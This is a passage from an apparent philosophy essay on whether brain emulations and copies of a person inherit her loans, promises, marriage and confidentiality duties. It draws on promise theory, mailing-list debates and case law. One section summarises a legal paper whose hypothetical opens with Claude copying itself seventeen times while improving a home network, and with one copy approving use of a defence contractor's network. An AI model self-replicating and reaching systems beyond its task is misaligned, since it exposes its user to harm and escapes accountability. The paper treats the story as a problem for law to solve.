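This seems to favour the emulation, which has none of Mara's body. But answers to the question about accounts are hard to interpret. Somebody who thinks that Jane went with her brain might still take the money from Jane's old account because it is still hers. That answer would look the same as one from somebody who thinks she went with her body. The story also contains no duplicates. The results suggest, at most, that our practice has no agreed rule for cases where a person's mind and body are separated.

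Anders Sandberg, whose work helped define the term "brain emulation", said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that contract law would need updating for cases in which someone copies one of the parties. He asked whether the contract would then apply to both the original and the copy. On an older mailing list, Charles Hixson asked whether his duplicate would have to fulfil a contract he had signed. On a practice view, people would have to decide on a rule and defend it as fair, because there is no existing answer to discover.

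### "I never agreed to this"

The best argument that the emulation is free is short:

1. A person has a promissory obligation only if she did something herself to take it on.
2. The emulation is not Mara.
3. Mara is the only one who did anything to take on the loan.
4. So the emulation has no promissory obligation to repay it.

The lender has granted the second premise, and the third is a fact about what happened in March. Almost every theory above supports the first. Even Rawls, who bases promises on rules, says that promises must be voluntary. The argument also doesn't depend on any difference between Mara and the emulation, because even being exactly like someone who signed doesn't amount to signing.

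Some people do seem able to bind others. An agent can sign for a client who has authorised the agent, and a guardian, who is supposed to act for the child's good, can sign for a child. Mara had no authorisation and was borrowing for herself.

The conclusion covers only *promissory* obligations. The emulation might still owe the lender something for another reason, such as having his money.

### "You remember agreeing to it"

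The lender can answer that the emulation is nothing like a stranger who receives someone else's bill. It remembers reading the terms, thinking them over for a night and deciding to sign, and it still thinks the decision was sensible. It may even live in the flat that the loan paid for. Together, these facts make "I never agreed to this" sound like a technicality.

The memory shows that the emulation would have agreed if the lender had asked it. Suppose the lender could use software to prove that Tom, the stranger from the earlier examples, would have accepted the same loan last March. Tom would owe nothing, since nobody offered him the loan and he didn't take it. What someone would have agreed to can matter when we can't ask her, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, but the lender can ask the emulation whenever he likes.

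In 2002 Dan Fabulich argued on a mailing list that whatever relationship connects you with your past self when you keep a promise also connects you with your duplicates. But he was describing what follows if you believe you are the same person as your copy, and the lender no longer believes that.

Schwitzgebel's essay contains a harder case for the emulation. A conscious machine called Shriya promises in July to give lectures in China, then dies in a parachuting accident. Her replacement, started from a backup made in March, doesn't remember the promise and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should honour it. If the backup were five years old, maybe she shouldn't, and if it came from Shriya's childhood, presumably not. So he doesn't think someone has to remember a promise to be bound by it. But the replacement also takes over Shriya's possessions, and Schwitzgebel thinks being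 the same person may be a matter of degree in such cases. His verdict seems to depend on how nearly she is still Shriya, which is the point the lender has conceded.

Sharing Mara's reasons doesn't give the emulation her obligation either. Owens points out that a conscientious person who has promised to go on holiday with you doesn't weigh a better invitation that arrives later. If she drops you for it, she wrongs you. Suppose a conference invites both Mara and the emulation to speak on the day of the thesis examination. Mara has to disregard the invitation. The emulation likes the student and finds his thesis interesting, so it has some reason to examine him, but it may weigh that against the conference and choose the conference without wronging him.

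The emulation's reasons may also change. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi (2018) argues that people rightly go on revising their values and that promises give priority to their older values over their newer ones. Each person can choose how much of this burden to accept by choosing how much to promise. Mara made that choice, but the emulation could not. If her promise overrode the emulation's later values, the emulation would bear a burden that someone else had decided was worth accepting.

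If the laboratory had scanned Mara destructively and the emulation had moved into her flat, its refusal to pay the lender would look plainly unfair. But the unfairness would depend on what the emulation received, not on what Mara promised. Suppose the flat is now worth 60,000. Fairness might require the emulation to hand over the flat or 60,000, but the loan agreement requires 90,000. If Mara had instead left the flat to a cousin who remembers nothing about the loan, the lender could make the same complaint about the cousin.

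We can remove the benefit by supposing that Mara is alive and living in the flat, while the emulation is on a server with no money. It remembers signing and shares her reasons as fully as before. If it still seems to owe the 90,000, the memory and the reasons were enough by themselves. I suspect most people will think it doesn't owe the money, which would mean that the lender's case was persuasive because of the flat.

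Some benefits are harder to take away. Suppose Mara spent the borrowed money on a statistics course, so the emulation wakes up knowing statistics. It can't return the knowledge, and it never chose to receive it. A daughter whose mother borrowed to pay for her schooling is in a similar position, and the lender can't demand repayment from her. If the emulation earns a good living from statistics and doesn't help Mara's lender, he may think it ungrateful, but it hasn't defaulted on a loan.

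### Selling a promise, and handing over a debt

The law does connect people to promises they took no part in making. When a lender sells a loan to a bank, the borrower owes the money to the bank instead, though she never promised it anything. Lawyers call this *assignment*, and Lewinsohn argues that it depends entirely on convention. If you agree to help a friend carry a piano into his house, he can't assign your help to his neighbour so that she is entitled to have the piano carried into hers. But once merchants have a practice of transferring debts among themselves, even one that no state recognises, a merchant who refuses to pay a debt's new holder wrongs him just as he would have wronged the original creditor.

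Theories that do without conventions have trouble explaining this. Mara never communicated with the bank that bought her loan, so most normative power theories can't explain why she owes it anything. Principle F requires her to have acted in order to assure the person she owes. Lewinsohn shows that whether she did depends on how the practice works:

- If she must take an extra step to make her promise transferable, then taking the step suggests that she meant the lender to be able to reassure buyers. This comes close enough to Scanlon's conditions.
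- If promises are transferable unless she says otherwise, we can infer only that she knew the lender could sell hers, not that this was part of her aim.
- If every promise is transferable and she can't opt out, it is harder still to infer any such aim.

But the buyer seems to have a valid claim in all three cases. Lewinsohn concludes that the convention itself helps determine whom she owes.

A lender can assign Mara's debt to a stranger, but this doesn't show that convention can make a stranger owe the debt. After an assignment, the person who must pay is still the person who promised, and she promised within a practice that allowed her creditor to change. Even then, the law doesn't allow a transfer that would make performance materially more burdensome for her. For example, a customer who is owed a delivery from a nearby shop can't transfer the right to somebody on the other side of town.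 Moving Mara's debt to the emulation would increase the emulation's burden from nothing to 90,000, a risk it never took on.

Handing over a duty is also harder on the promisee. Mara hardly cares which bank she pays, but the lender cares very much who is paying him, and he lent to Mara because she had a salary. If she could pass her debt to a penniless emulation without asking him, she could escape it in an afternoon. So moving a duty completely seems to need agreement from two people, the new debtor and the promisee, who must release the old one. Without the lender's agreement, Mara can still have the emulation help her to pay, as a builder can use a subcontractor, but she remains answerable if it doesn't. (Debts do pass to estates and successor companies, though usually along with something to pay them from.)

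Conventions can cancel debts as well as move them. A bankruptcy court can discharge what a debtor still owes after her property has gone to her creditors. Lewinsohn thinks she then has no moral obligation to pay her commercial creditors, but still owes what she borrowed from friends and family. A convention about copies might also distinguish commercial debts from personal promises, so that copies inherit bank loans, where lenders can charge for the risk, but not promises like the one to the student. Or a society might decide that copies start free of debt because people shouldn't be tied to their creditors for ever, a reason Lewinsohn finds behind many kinds of debt relief. A lender who knew that rule in advance could set his interest rate accordingly.

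### Asking the copy to promise

The lender can avoid most of this dispute by asking the emulation for its own promise. Sandberg similarly proposed, in a 1997 mailing-list post, that people who copy themselves should renegotiate social contracts such as marriage. If the emulation ratifies the loan, it has bound itself, assured the lender and said the words that the practice requires.

A good emulation of Mara will probably agree to take on her debt, because she is proud of paying what she owes. We should still ask it, because being able to predict someone's consent doesn't replace getting it. The lender looked at Mara's credit history to predict whether she would pay, and he still needed her signature. Likewise, if your friend always lets you borrow her car, you should still ask before taking it.

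The new promise matters most when the prediction is out of date. On the first morning, the emulation would probably pay even if it hadn't promised. Three years later, it may have projects of its own and no longer want to repay the loan. If it promised, it has to repay anyway and owes the lender an apology if it doesn't, whereas without a promise it is free to change its mind.

Asking also lets the emulation propose different terms, which a prediction would never reveal. It has no salary yet, and if it takes on the whole 90,000 it may fail to meet a commitment through lack of caution. It might offer to pay a tenth of whatever it earns. It might promise only to *try* to pay, one of the ways of limiting a commitment that Bagchi discusses. The lender can refuse these terms and keep his claim against Mara, and if he accepts them he needn't release her. (Whether he can then collect from both is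 a question about shared debts.)

It matters why the answer is predictable. A post on Econlib (2016) about *The Age of Em*, a book on a future economy of emulations, argues that employers could select people with docile personalities for copying. Suppose the laboratory scans Mara on fifty days, starts an emulation from each scan, and shows each emulation the loan agreement. It keeps the one that signs most readily and deletes the rest. If that emulation knew nothing of the selection, its promise may well be sincere and voluntary, and I am inclined to think that it binds. But its agreement is much weaker evidence that the terms are fair. When many people accept an offer, that is ordinarily some sign that it is reasonable, because those who dislike it can refuse, whereas here the laboratory deleted the emulations that would have refused.

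### When refusing means being switched off

The laboratory might instead tell a single emulation to ratify Mara's debts or be shut down. This looks like duress. Few people think a man owes a mugger the 500 he promised to be let go. Rawls says a promise must be voluntary, and Principle F applies only to someone who *voluntarily* leads another person to expect something.

The laboratory could say that it has made an offer, not a threat, because the emulation has no right to free computing time. An employer who won't hire Mara unless she signs a confidentiality agreement isn't coercing her, and a patient who agrees to pay for an operation she would die without still owes the surgeon the fee.

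But the surgeon didn't cause the illness. The laboratory chose to start the emulation and controls the switch, so it is more like a lifeguard who pushes a man into a lake and then asks what he will pay to be pulled out. The emulation would never have existed without the laboratory, but a child would never have existed without her parents either, and that doesn't entitle them to threaten her life.

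What the laboratory demands also matters. If it can't afford to run the emulation, it may reasonably ask the emulation to earn its running costs, and an emulation that agreed would be in the same position as anyone who has to work to eat. But repaying Mara's loan doesn't help cover those costs, so in demanding it the laboratory would be using its control over the emulation's survival to get something unrelated.

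Being switched off may also be less final for an emulation than death is for a human. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", as when one is restored from a backup and loses only its latest memories. So a threat to pause an emulation and save its state is milder than a threat to delete it, but a promise made to avoid being paused indefinitely would still be hard to call voluntary.

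Emulations may face worse threats than these. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) expects conscious emulations to be vulnerable. The Econlib post describes a scenario in which employers run a few dozen copies of a worker, use life-or-death incentives to find out how well they can perform, and then threaten all the copies with horrible pain unless they match that performance. A copy's promise under such a threat would give the promisee very little evidence of what the copy would do once the threat was gone.

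The lender may not have threatened anyone. If he knows how the laboratory got its answer, he can't fairly hold the emulation to it. If he doesn't know, Principle F still doesn't bind the emulation, because it didn't act voluntarily, whoever made the threat. A practice might protect him anyway. Lewinsohn notes that American law treats some innocent buyers of debts favourably, and leaves open whether such a buyer can ever have a stronger right than the original promisee. But it would be odd to protect the lender by binding the emulation when the laboratory made the threat.

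It would be better to make it safe for the emulation to refuse before asking it to repay the loan. Mara could set aside enough money before the scan to run the emulation for a year, whatever it answers. Someone who doesn't control the server could then ask it, after giving it time to understand its situation. If it agrees, the lender has good reason to treat its promise as binding.

### If the answer is no

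If Mara is alive, the lender loses nothing he had before the scan when the emulation refuses to pay, because she still owes him the debt. If the scan destroyed her, he has lost the future salary he was counting on, as he would have if she had died in the ordinary way.

Philosophers often hold that even a justified breach of a promise creates a duty to apologize, and perhaps to compensate. That duty falls on whoever broke the promise. If Mara arranged a destructive scan knowing that it would stop her from examining the thesis, she wronged the student unless he agreed or she had a good enough reason, and her estate may owe him something. The emulation hasn't broken any promise, so it has no such duty.

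Mara's emulation does have to tell the lender plainly that it doesn't intend to pay. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), Scanlon's Principle F requires people to do what they have led others to expect, whereas his other principles sometimes let them give a warning instead. The emulation has given no assurance, but its voice and manner make people expect it to act as Mara would, so it seems to need only to give a warning.

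The emulation also mustn't profit from the lender's mistake. Lee, in *Scanlon's Principle M*, reproduces a principle that forbids getting someone to do something by leading him to expect a return that you don't intend to give, when you can foresee that he will lose significantly by it. Suppose the emulation wants the lender to delay his claim on Mara's estate, and hints that it will pay him in full if he waits until spring. If it intends to pay nothing, it wrongs him, though it still owes him none of the 90,000 under her agreement. It should return any of his money that it holds.

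The student needs the warning sooner than the lender does, because he is about to spend 400 on travel. The emulation remembers the date and knows where Mara keeps her notes on his thesis. Calling him before he buys the ticket would take a few minutes, and anyone who knew what it knows ought to do the same.

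## If several copies are bound, who has to do what?

Suppose the emulation and a second one from the same scan both agree to take on Mara's commitments while Mara is still alive. All three are then bound by the commitments she made. If Lewis is right that every copy signed, they are bound even without agreeing. It isn't obvious whether the lender should get three repayments or the student three examiners.

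According to Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, someone who makes a promise communicates a reason for acting for the promisee's sake, and this reason is the promise's *point*. For example, Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can find her in the crowd at a rally. If she comes to prefer a yellow coat that is just as easy to spot, and tells him in time, she may generally wear that instead. In another example, Alice tells Brandon that she will be in front of the pub at eight, because they would both like a drink. She wouldn't keep her promise if she arrived at eight and left a minute later. Riedener and Schwind don't discuss copies, but we can ask what the point of each of Mara's promises requires when three people have made that promise.

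### Keeping quiet, turning up and being married

The confidentiality agreement is meant to keep the employer's work from outsiders, so everyone who knows about the work has to keep quiet. All three can do so at once, and Mara's silence doesn't excuse a leak in Lima. The employer is still worse off than before, even if the emulations are as careful as Mara. If each of them independently has a 99% chance of keeping the secret for a year, the chance that all three keep it is about 97%. With a hundred copies, it would be about 37%.

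Other promises set a limit. Suppose Mara told the people who share a computer with her that she would use no more than a tenth of its capacity. If she and her two emulations each used a tenth, the other users would lose three tenths. Her promise was meant to leave enough for those users, so she and the emulations have one tenth to share.

The student needs only one examiner, so once the Oslo copy has examined his thesis, Mara and the Lima copy have nothing left to do. But he may not have to accept the Oslo copy in Mara's place. Riedener and Schwind hold that a substitute must clearly serve the point of the promise at least as well as the original act. An emulation might meet that condition if the student only wanted a competent reading. If he also wanted Mara's name on the report, he can insist on Mara.

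Crocker (2002) asked in *The nature of obligation* whether he could fulfil a contract for his services by subcontracting his duplicate. He posted the question to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed technologies for extending and altering human life. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that he could, so long as nobody coerced the duplicate. That condition protects the duplicate, but not a client who had reasons for wanting Crocker himself.

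Until somebody examines the thesis, all three have to make sure that one of them will. Two emulations newly started from the same scan will tend to reason alike, so each may conclude that the other is going, which would leave the student without an examiner. They need to talk to each other or have a rule such as "whoever started running first goes".

Suppose Mara is also married. Crocker wondered whether one copy of him could keep his medical insurance, another his life insurance and a third his marriage. Smigrodzki thought that copies could divide most things as they liked, but not a marriage, unless the spouse had agreed beforehand. This seems right, since Mara's husband agreed to share his life with one person. Sandberg suggested that some countries might annul the first marriage and register a new partnership of three. Her husband would presumably have to agree to that.

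The emulations' duties to the husband are also unclear. Any of the three could look after him when he is ill, and all three could be faithful to him. But if he stays with Mara, it would be cruel to expect two emulations to stay celibate for a man they don't live with. Riedener and Schwind describe a woman called Melody, who promised to be faithful to Lynn and then ruined their relationship with a long affair. She owes Lynn an apology, but she doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate, because the promise no longer has a point. For the same reason, an emulation outside Mara's marriage probably doesn't have to be faithful to her husband.

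### Who pays the 90,000?

The loan agreement is meant to return the lender's money, but that purpose doesn't determine how three debtors should split the repayment. The table compares three possible rules, leaving out interest.

| Rule | Lender gets if all can pay | Lender gets if the Lima copy can't pay | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debt multiplies | 270,000 | 180,000 | 90,000 for each who pays |
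| The debt divides | 90,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 for each who pays |
| Joint and several liability | 90,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 each, or 45,000 each if only two can pay |

If the debt multiplies, the lender gains an extra 180,000 just because a laboratory ran a program twice. One might defend this on the grounds that three workers earn three salaries. In the 2002 exchange, Hal Finney observed that copying a person doubles their earning power but not their assets, and he was inclined to let judges decide whether to double a criminal's fine. But a fine is a punishment, whereas repaying a loan only returns what the lender handed over. DataPacRat makes a similar distinction in *Contract and identity law updated for forks*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum. If someone commits a crime and is then copied, the victim should receive full restitution once, no matter which of them pays. If the aim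 is to deter crime or protect the public, each of them would probably have to serve the whole sentence.

If the debt is split, the lender has to collect from three debtors and loses 30,000 for each one who can't pay. If Mara could have paid the whole sum herself, by having herself copied she has made his loan less safe without asking him.

Under joint and several liability, he can demand the full 90,000 from any of them. If the Oslo copy pays, it can recover 30,000 each from Mara and the Lima copy. If the Lima copy has no money, Mara and the Oslo copy would normally share the loss and pay 45,000 each. The debtors now bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

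This may give the lender more protection than he had before. Suppose each debtor independently has a 20% chance of being unable to pay anything and can otherwise pay in full. With Mara alone, the lender had an 80% chance of being repaid. With all three jointly and severally liable, he has a 99.2% chance, and he paid nothing for the improvement. The real gain would be smaller, because people with identical skills are likely to lose their jobs at the same time.

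Equal shares are also unfair if Mara kept all the money. Suppose she still has the 90,000 and the emulations have only their wages. The lender collects the full sum from the Oslo copy, which recovers 30,000 from each of the others. Mara keeps 60,000, while the emulations have paid 60,000 between them for money they never received. Treating the emulations as guarantors would be fairer. A guarantor who pays the debt can recover the whole amount from the debtor, so the Oslo copy could recover 90,000 from Mara. The law could also require the lender to ask Mara first. He would still have extra security, and the emulations would lose money only if she couldn't pay.

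### Schemes from people who expected to be copied

In the 2002 exchange, Smigrodzki proposed making the original and each *fork*, or duplicate, "jointly and serially responsible" for everything the original owed. He meant joint and several liability. Under his proposal, the original and the forks could agree on unequal shares, as long as nobody was coerced and they bargained from an equal starting position.

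Finney thought promises should sometimes bind copies, but not always. He too worried that people would use copying to escape their obligations if promises never bound copies. But if promises always bound them, a copy could never go off to Mars, because the original might have an accident and leave the copy to keep his promises. Where money would be an adequate substitute, Finney proposed that a dead original's estate pay the promisee a penalty before the copy inherits anything. But he also thought a person must be able to bind a copy "at the instant of its birth". Otherwise, he feared, copying would become illegal or nobody would be able to make a binding contract. Lee Corbin agreed that the solution was mostly to extend the range of contracts.

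I think Finney's first proposal removes much of the need for his second. If the estate compensates the promisee, the promisee doesn't also need a claim on the copy. A borrower could still spend everything before the scan, but a loan agreement that required him to set money aside first would prevent that without putting anyone else in debt.

Crocker asked whether he could sign for his duplicate in advance, since he would know everything it knew and share its motives. Hixson doubted that their motives would stay the same. If Crocker and his duplicate played chess, he pointed out, only one would want white to win. An agreement about who pays a debt creates the same conflict, because each will want the other to pay.

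Sandberg's scheme was the most elaborate. Everyone would belong to a *copyhood*, which for most people would have only one member. Making a copy would create something like a company, jointly owned by the original and the copies. If one of them died without paying a debt, the debt could pass to the copyhood. A member could leave with a share of the assets, but only after settling any debts. Dan Fabulich objected that someone could copy himself, have the copy leave the copyhood, and then have it commit murder and kill itself. He concluded that nobody should be able to leave and that a copyhood should count as a single moral entity. Sandberg replied, "Even after a million years?" and asked whether this would also apply to a copy that had undergone a religious conversion or could no longer control its impulses because of brain damage.

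The exit rule also has a problem that they didn't discuss. A copy can't leave until somebody has settled the debts, so a copy without money may never be able to leave. Company law may not help the lender much either. The owners of an ordinary limited company don't have to pay its debts themselves, so the lender gets nothing from a copyhood that has no assets.

A partnership might suit him better, because partners are usually personally liable. The legal scholar Bayern quotes a 1984 New Hampshire case, *Shortlidge v. Gutoski*, which held that members of an association organised for profit are jointly liable for contract debts validly incurred in its name. So emulations who went into business together might become liable for each other's business debts. That would not by itself make them liable for the 90,000, which Mara borrowed in her own name before there was any association.

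Later schemes also try to tie debts to property. DataPacRat suggests that making a copy should automatically create a contract, as marriage does in some places, giving the original and the copy joint ownership of the original's property until they separate. The two should also keep careful records of who split from whom and when, so that neither has to answer for what the other did afterwards. Orion's Arm's *Copy Rights*, written for a science-fiction setting, describes a similar arrangement in the form of a corporation. It also describes a stranger one, in which only the group of copies has rights. Debts would be easier to collect because the group would owe them, but the serious drawback is that erasing one copy without permission would count only as vandalism.

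The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies of one human a *clan* and expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families. He therefore expects clans to become units of finance and liability. This is a prediction, not an argument that copies ought to pay one another's debts, and it depends on clan members continuing to trust each other. They would have a reason to do so if lenders offered better terms to clans that guaranteed their members' debts.

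Hanson's chapter *Rules* suggests that copies could also serve as evidence. If someone has erased an emulation, a court could ask its close copies what it would have wanted. An archived copy from just before an event could show what the person knew and intended. If Mara and the student disagreed about what she had promised in the corridor, an archived copy from that evening would be a good witness. The Oslo copy would be a worse one because it might have to do the examining, and so would have a stake in the answer.

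### Estates, companies and countries

Courts and governments already have rules for obligations that outlive whoever took them on. None fits copies exactly, but they developed through many real disputes.

When a person dies, her estate pays her debts before her heirs receive anything. In England and the United States, the heirs generally don't have to make up a shortfall from their own money. In some countries, such as France, they do by default, but they can refuse the inheritance or limit their liability to its value. If Mara died in the scan and left the Oslo copy her flat, the lender could recover the flat's value of 60,000 and would lose the other 30,000. That is what fairness seemed to require of an emulation that hadn't agreed to pay, but the analogy has two problems. If Mara survives the scan, there is no estate. And an ordinary borrower's ability to earn dies with her, which is partly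 why lenders accept the loss, whereas an emulation preserves that ability. It can also do things no executor could, such as examine a thesis with Mara's judgement.

When a company divides, somebody has to decide which of the resulting companies owes what. Under European Union law on the division of public companies, if a creditor can't get paid by the company that took over a debt, the other companies created or enlarged by the division are jointly and severally liable. Member states may limit this liability to the net assets each received. If the same limit applied to Mara's copies, an emulation that received nothing would owe nothing, and one that received 20,000 would owe at most 20,000.

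Texas law gives companies more freedom. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used it to move legal claims about its talcum powder into a new company, which filed for bankruptcy within days. A federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy case dismissed in 2023 because the new company had funding from Johnson & Johnson and wasn't in financial distress. Someone who could choose which copy inherited her debts might try something similar.

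A company is a better model for an estate than for a copy, because nobody wrongs a company by creating it with debts. Its owners, workers and creditors are the ones who gain or lose. But an emulation that starts life with 90,000 of debt may itself suffer because of it.

The law of *state succession* covers what happens to a country's obligations when it divides. Under the 1978 Vienna Convention on succession to treaties, treaties that covered the whole state generally continue to bind a part that breaks away. But a former colony is not bound by its former ruler's treaties and can choose which to join. A copy shares the original's past, as a breakaway state does, but like a colony it had no say in what the original agreed to. Few countries have joined the convention, and new states have often settled the matter by negotiation.

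The end of the Soviet Union involved several of the kinds of commitment that Mara has. Only one country could take the Soviet permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and the other former republics supported Russia's claim to it. Several republics had accepted joint and several liability for the Soviet foreign debt, but Russia later took over nearly all of it in return for Soviet assets abroad. An arms treaty with the United States limited the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and in 1992 the four republics with nuclear weapons on their territory agreed to share that limit rather than each get its own.

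When an estate, a company or a country breaks up, each successor gets only part of what there was, so it makes sense to give it part of the debt. Copying doesn't divide a mind, so the Oslo and Lima copies each have all of Mara's memories and skills, though together they may have none of her money. The copies' shares of the money can therefore guide us in dividing the loan, but we have no similar shares to guide us in dividing the examination.

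### Which AI did it?

So far we have assumed that everyone knows how many copies there are and which one did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) discusses AI agents for which neither is clear. In its opening story, set in 2030, a man lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improve his home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems and a network-mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something calling itself a version of Claude approved one of the proposed connections, but nobody claims it, and some of the other agents no longer exist. It is unclear whether the eighteen Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

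Arbel and colleagues use *thin identity* to mean tracing each thing an AI does to a human who can answer for it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) think the law needs to hold only humans responsible, because AI programs are technologies and not responsible actors. Arbel and colleagues think this isn't enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, since the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped it. And even people who use AI agents carefully can't check every decision the agents make.

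So they also want *thick identity*, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. A penalty can then fall on the unit that did the harm and deter it from doing so again. They claim AI systems don't need to be conscious for this to work, only to pursue goals that a penalty can obstruct.

Their proposal is the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The human owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems. An action legally counts as the company's only if it carries the certificate. The company also pays for its AI systems' computing power. A manager may lose those resources if it shares control with an AI that has different goals, so it has a reason to choose carefully. Badly run A-corps will tend to run out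 of money. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave, over time, like a single agent with stable goals.

The same approach could make new promises by Mara's emulations much simpler, though they are not writing about copies of people. If the emulations ran an A-corp that borrowed money, the A-corp would owe the debt, no matter how many emulations it employed or which of them signed. The lender could check the certificate instead of asking whether he was dealing with Oslo or Lima.

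It wouldn't help him with the loan Mara had already taken out, because the A-corp didn't borrow that money. It would also work less well for secrets than for debts. An emulation that left the A-corp would still know them, and the employer could sue the A-corp for damages but couldn't make the work secret again. Because humans must own every A-corp, an emulation of Mara could manage one but not own it, which would be hard to justify if the emulation were a person.

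### Letting one copy off

Suppose the student tells Mara not to bother with the examination. If he has given up his thesis, he no longer needs any examiner, so he has released all three. If he has found that he works better with the Oslo copy, he has released only Mara and perhaps the Lima copy. His words may be the same in both cases, so the copies should ask what he means before they all make other plans.

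The employer can also release only one copy from secrecy, for example so that the Lima copy can answer a regulator's questions. But if the employer lets the Lima copy publish everything, the others will soon have no secret left to keep. Riedener and Schwind hold that a duty ends when the reason the promisor communicated for it no longer applies. In their pub example, Alice no longer has to turn up at eight if a curfew prevents her and Brandon from having their drink.

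Releasing one person from a shared debt affects the others. Suppose the lender cancels the Lima copy's obligation. If he can still collect the full 90,000 from the other two, and they can't recover anything from the Lima copy, each of them pays 45,000 instead of 30,000, and the lender gives up nothing. A fairer rule would reduce his claim by the Lima copy's share, so the other two would owe him 60,000.

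Older English and American law went much further, because releasing one joint debtor could release them all. Creditors avoided this by promising not to sue one debtor instead of formally releasing him, and courts and legislatures have since largely abandoned the rule. The rule would be especially dangerous with copies, since the lender might not know how many there were. But if he tells Mara to forget about the loan, without knowing that she has any copies, he presumably means he doesn't want the money back. It would be odd for him to go to Oslo the next day and demand it.

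### When one copy breaks its word

If the Lima copy leaks the employer's work, Mara and the Oslo copy haven't broken their word, since each was responsible for her own silence. The employer may still want to cut off their access. Smigrodzki, writing about crime, argued that one copy's behaviour gives "a very good insight" into the probable behaviour of the others, and concluded that it was reasonable to punish all the copies. Corbin also thought it might become necessary to hold all close duplicates accountable, because intentions are hard to establish, though he admitted this was a little like punishing a whole village for what a few partisans had done.

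Smigrodzki's evidence is good, but it doesn't support punishment. If the Lima copy leaked the work a day after the scan, the manager has strong reason to worry about the Oslo copy and should probably take away its files. But the Oslo copy hasn't done anything to deserve punishment. The evidence also gets weaker as the copies diverge. After ten years, a leak in Lima may reflect the Lima copy's circumstances more than the character they once shared.

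Sometimes a copy shares the fault for what another copy does. Finney discussed someone who plans a crime, copies himself and leaves one of the two to carry it out. He thought a copy should be guilty if the plan was made before the copying and somebody had already taken a definite step towards carrying it out. If Mara had arranged to meet a journalist before the scan, and the Lima copy kept the appointment, Mara could hardly say the leak had nothing to do with her.

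Mara and the Oslo copy may still have duties after the leak. Riedener and Schwind give the example of Nathan, who promised his children to give up tobacco and then smoked a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, and he must still not start smoking again, because the reason for his promise remains. Similarly, if the Lima copy leaks one of ten results, the others must go on protecting the remaining nine.

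### When the promisee is the one who gets copied

So far only the promisor has had copies. Now suppose a laboratory copies the student without harming him. He and his emulation both remember Mara's promise, and both want to pass.

If the thesis is already finished, one examination may be enough for both students, and the university only has to decide who gets the degree. But if they write different theses, examining both would be twice as much work for Mara. The point of her promise seems to apply to both, since each needs a fair reading of his thesis. But she offered to examine one thesis on one day. He couldn't have made her task harder by transferring his claim, and he shouldn't be able to do so by copying himself. So Mara owes one examination, and the two students have to agree on who gets it. If they can't, the one who was in the corridor seems to have the better claim.

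Arenamontanus, another member of the role-playing forum, imagines a society that handles this through *forking clauses*. If someone who has paid for a security service copies himself, his contract goes to one "prime" copy, and the other has the right to open an identical contract. This works because the second copy pays its own monthly fee, so the company gains a customer. The student paid Mara nothing, so a second examination would only take up another day of her time.

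The same reasoning applies if the lender is copied. Two people then remember lending Mara 90,000, but the money left the account only once. She owes 90,000 in total, and her main problem is deciding whom to pay. If she pays the wrong one before learning that there are two, the other should ask his double for the money, not Mara.

A promisee and her emulation can also disagree about whether to release Mara from a promise. Suppose a friend told Mara about an illness, and Mara promised not to tell anyone. The friend's emulation says it no longer minds who knows, but the friend herself minds very much. Mara should keep quiet, because the emulation can give up its own claim to her silence but not the friend's.

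## Do confidentiality, safety pledges and research norms bind a researcher's copy?

Mara promised her friend to tell nobody about the illness. Her emulation knows about it but has promised nothing. If the emulation told the neighbours, "I never promised" would still be a poor excuse. Simply knowing some things seems to oblige people to keep them secret, whereas knowing about a loan of 90,000 doesn't oblige anyone to repay it.

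So the conclusions about the loan may not apply to Mara's work. Her obligations to her employer, under her public pledge and under her field's norms have different grounds, and whether each one binds her copy depends on its grounds. No court has ruled on a person's emulation, so the legal conclusions here extend existing law to a new case.

### Signing an agreement and knowing a secret

As a contract, Mara's confidentiality agreement works like the loan. It binds her emulation only if the emulation is Mara or has ratified it. The same goes for any special terms, such as a ban on joining a competitor for a year or a fixed payment for each leak.

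The employer also has a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's signature. In the Chancery Division's *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), an English case, Mr Coco had designed an engine for a moped and spent three months discussing it with a company that might build it. He gave the company drawings and a list of suppliers. The two sides never agreed terms, the talks broke down, and the company brought out a moped of its own with a piston to Coco's design. Both sides accepted that no contract had ever existed. The judge, Robert Megarry, held that there can be a duty of confidence without one, and that someone who complains of a breach normally has to show three things:

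1. The information was confidential in nature.
2. Somebody imparted it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who had imparted it.

On the second point, Megarry asked whether a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised that she was getting the information in confidence. He imagined a bystander asking Coco and the company at the outset whether they ought to have an express agreement about secrecy, and thought they would have replied, testily, that it was obvious. (He refused the injunction that Coco wanted, but judges still use his three conditions.)

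Mara's emulation fits the second condition awkwardly, because it got the employer's results from a scanner and nobody imparted them to it. Lord Goff stated the duty more broadly in the House of Lords' Spycatcher decision, *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990). The government had sued newspapers for reporting the contents of memoirs by Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5. Goff said the duty arises when confidential information comes to someone's knowledge, even if nobody handed it to her, and she has notice that it is confidential, so that it would be just to stop her from passing it on. His examples include an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street, and a private diary that a passer-by picks up.

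People who break this duty can owe large sums even if they promised nothing. *The Sunday Times*, which had bought the right to serialise Wright's book, printed the first instalment two days before the book came out in the United States. The judges held that the newspaper had to hand over its profits from that instalment.

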